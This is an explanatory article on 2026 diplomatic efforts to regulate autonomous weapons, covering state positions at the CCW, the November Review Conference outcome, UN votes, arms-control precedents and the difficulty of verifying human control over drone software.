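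The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would avoid some of the hardest judgments for a machine. For example, a soldier who surrenders gains legal protection at once, but software may not recognise the gesture. However, soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so the ban would prohibit a use that armies value highly.

### What governments want and why

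By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the convention's membership. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of open-ended discussion would settle nothing. Support grew to around 100 states by November, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

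Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should decide how people control them. Some weapons could plausibly reduce harm, because a machine does not panic or seek revenge. But that is not an argument against rules, since a treaty could allow those weapons and ban the others.

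The United States prefers to spell out how existing law applies and leave governments to impose their own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. In September its delegate asked for several more years of work, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges of national practice. The delegate's reasons were that the technology was changing quickly and important legal questions remained open, which is true but will probably still be true in 2028.

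India's delegate said that countries "inhabit different security realities". India worries that strict rules could stigmatise a new technology and impede legitimate research. It wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

China supports developing rules within the CCW, and at the November conference it said it supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian. Such a protocol would restrict China little if other countries accepted its very narrow definition of unacceptable weapons.

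The positions of some American allies are unclear. France and Germany joined a call by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate, yet Antena 3 lists both among the opponents of a binding law. France's September statement may explain the contradiction. Its delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would also work towards any mandate that everyone could accept. Turkey was clearer, and said on record at a UN meeting that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

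### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching treaty negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate became weaker. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

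- **Early in the week.** A clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- **Friday afternoon.** A new proposal called for a "framework protocol", which would mainly specify how existing law applied.
- **About 2 a.m. on Saturday.** The text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding.
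- **About 3:30 a.m.** After Russia objected, the text proposed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The members adopted this last wording. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is more than the old mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the members did not agree to negotiate a treaty or ban any weapon, and any of them can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible.

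Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. However, the Americans had suggested taking five years, according to RBC-Ukraine. Russia made the final objection, but the United States did not want a binding treaty either, so it might have blocked one if Russia had given way.

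### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee (the First Committee) and then in full session. No country has a veto in the Assembly, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. The table gives the votes for and against, and the abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | American vote |
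|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against |

The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that Russia and India voted against the committee's first resolution on these weapons in 2023, and that China abstained. Russia complained that the General Assembly was undermining the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In October 2026, 163 states supported the First Committee's latest resolution, which called for negotiations on an instrument.

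The American vote changed after President Trump replaced President Biden. In September 2025 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. That December it also voted against two related resolutions, as the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records. One set up informal talks on military AI and passed by 167 votes to 5. The other demanded human control over nuclear command systems and passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

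Britain and France joined the United States in opposing the nuclear resolution, though all three had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. A government that votes against a resolution therefore doesn't necessarily reject the resolution's main aim. It may object to the wording, or to letting other countries supervise its weapons.

### What made earlier limits hold

In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States had been developing such weapons, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale, but no army depended on them. The protocol has no inspectors, yet blinding lasers have not come into common use. Armies gave up little, because the ban is narrow and lets them keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident. Diplomats could write a similarly narrow rule for autonomous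 weapons, but armies would find it much harder to give up drones that keep working when the enemy jams them.

When the CCW fails to ban a weapon, willing governments can write their own treaty, as they did for landmines. In 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited governments to negotiate a separate treaty, and 122 signed it in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined, and together they destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The treaty also discouraged the trade in mines among countries that had not joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew because they feared Russia, which the treaty did not bind.

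Løvold wants countries to pursue an autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW as well as within it. Such a treaty could set a standard and protect civilians in wars between its members. But countries that feared a drone attack from Russia or China would have the same reason to leave as Poland did. South Africa wants a treaty but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the CCW brings the military powers together with other states. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a special conference on a new protocol.

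The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and nearly every country has joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and international inspectors visit the sites and take samples. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria still used sarin and chlorine after joining, and Britain concluded that Russian agents had used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. But investigators could prove which substances the attackers had used, while for years the West could not prove Soviet cheating on biological weapons.

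Chemicals such as chlorine have peaceful uses, as drone software does, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. That approach could in principle work for autonomous weapons. However, violations may be harder to detect, because a deleted program may leave no trace outside the computer that ran it, while sarin leaves traces that a laboratory can find weeks later. Modern armies also had less need for chemical weapons because protective clothing reduced their effect, whereas autonomous drones are becoming more useful.

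### The same drone with different software

An engineer can make a piloted drone autonomous by changing its software so that the drone approves attacks itself. The hardware stays the same, so an inspector who examined the drone could not know what software it would run the next day.

The December 2025 draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selects and attacks targets. The group's final 2026 report leaves out this rule, one of the most important for software. France listed such reviews among the missing points, and the United States said the experts had run out of time to agree on when and how to conduct them. Even the 2025 draft relied on each state to review its own weapons, and it encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily while respecting military and commercial secrets.

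Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a way to check human control after an attack:

1. The weapon system records the sensor images, the operator's approval and the time.
2. A program turns the record into a short code, called a hash, which would change if anyone altered the record.
3. The government promptly gives the hash to an international body but keeps the record secret.
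4. If investigators later suspect an illegal attack, the government shows them the record, and they check that it matches the hash.

This would make it hard to invent an approval afterwards, and secrets would not have to be revealed in advance. But a government could leave some attacks out of the system or have a program enter the approvals. Even a genuine record would prove only that somebody pressed a button, so the Israeli officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each target could have produced perfect records.

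Investigators could instead look at how weapons behave in combat. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each attack, approving 200 takes about 33 minutes. If 200 drones each attacked a target within two minutes, the army would have needed at least 17 operators to approve every attack. If it had only one, the drones probably attacked without individual approval. The accused government could claim that it had more operators, or that they had marked the targets before launch. This method might reveal large-scale autonomous attacks, but only after they had happened.

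A treaty could also limit things that inspectors can see, such as the number of attack drones. This would be easier to verify, but it would also restrict piloted drones, which Ukraine needs for its defence. If a treaty banned only autonomous weapons, a country could obey it in peacetime and keep autonomous software ready for the first day of a war. Its rivals would expect this and prepare their own software, so a ban without good verification might leave much of the security dilemma in place.

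### Declarations, summits and the US–China dialogue

Governments have also tried making commitments without a treaty. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Under it, states should test their systems, train operators, review weapons for legality and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The Biden administration removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons before the first states endorsed the declaration that November. The declaration could spread good testing practices, since armies have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, but it does not ban anything or provide for inspections.

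The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same month. The commitments made there are voluntary, and the United States and China have become less willing to make them. Around 60 states, including both countries, supported the first summit's call to action in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

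The United States and China have since begun to talk directly. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Antena 3 reports that during the Geneva conference in November, American officials said the two presidents had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week.

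The announcement set up talks but did not limit any weapon. If a drone fired by mistake in the Taiwan Strait, one government could still use an incident channel to tell the other that it had been an accident, but the channel would be too slow to stop an exchange that lasted seconds. The two countries could also agree on limits without waiting for the rest of the CCW. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. It never took effect, but less than three years later governments opened the worldwide Chemical Weapons Convention for signature.
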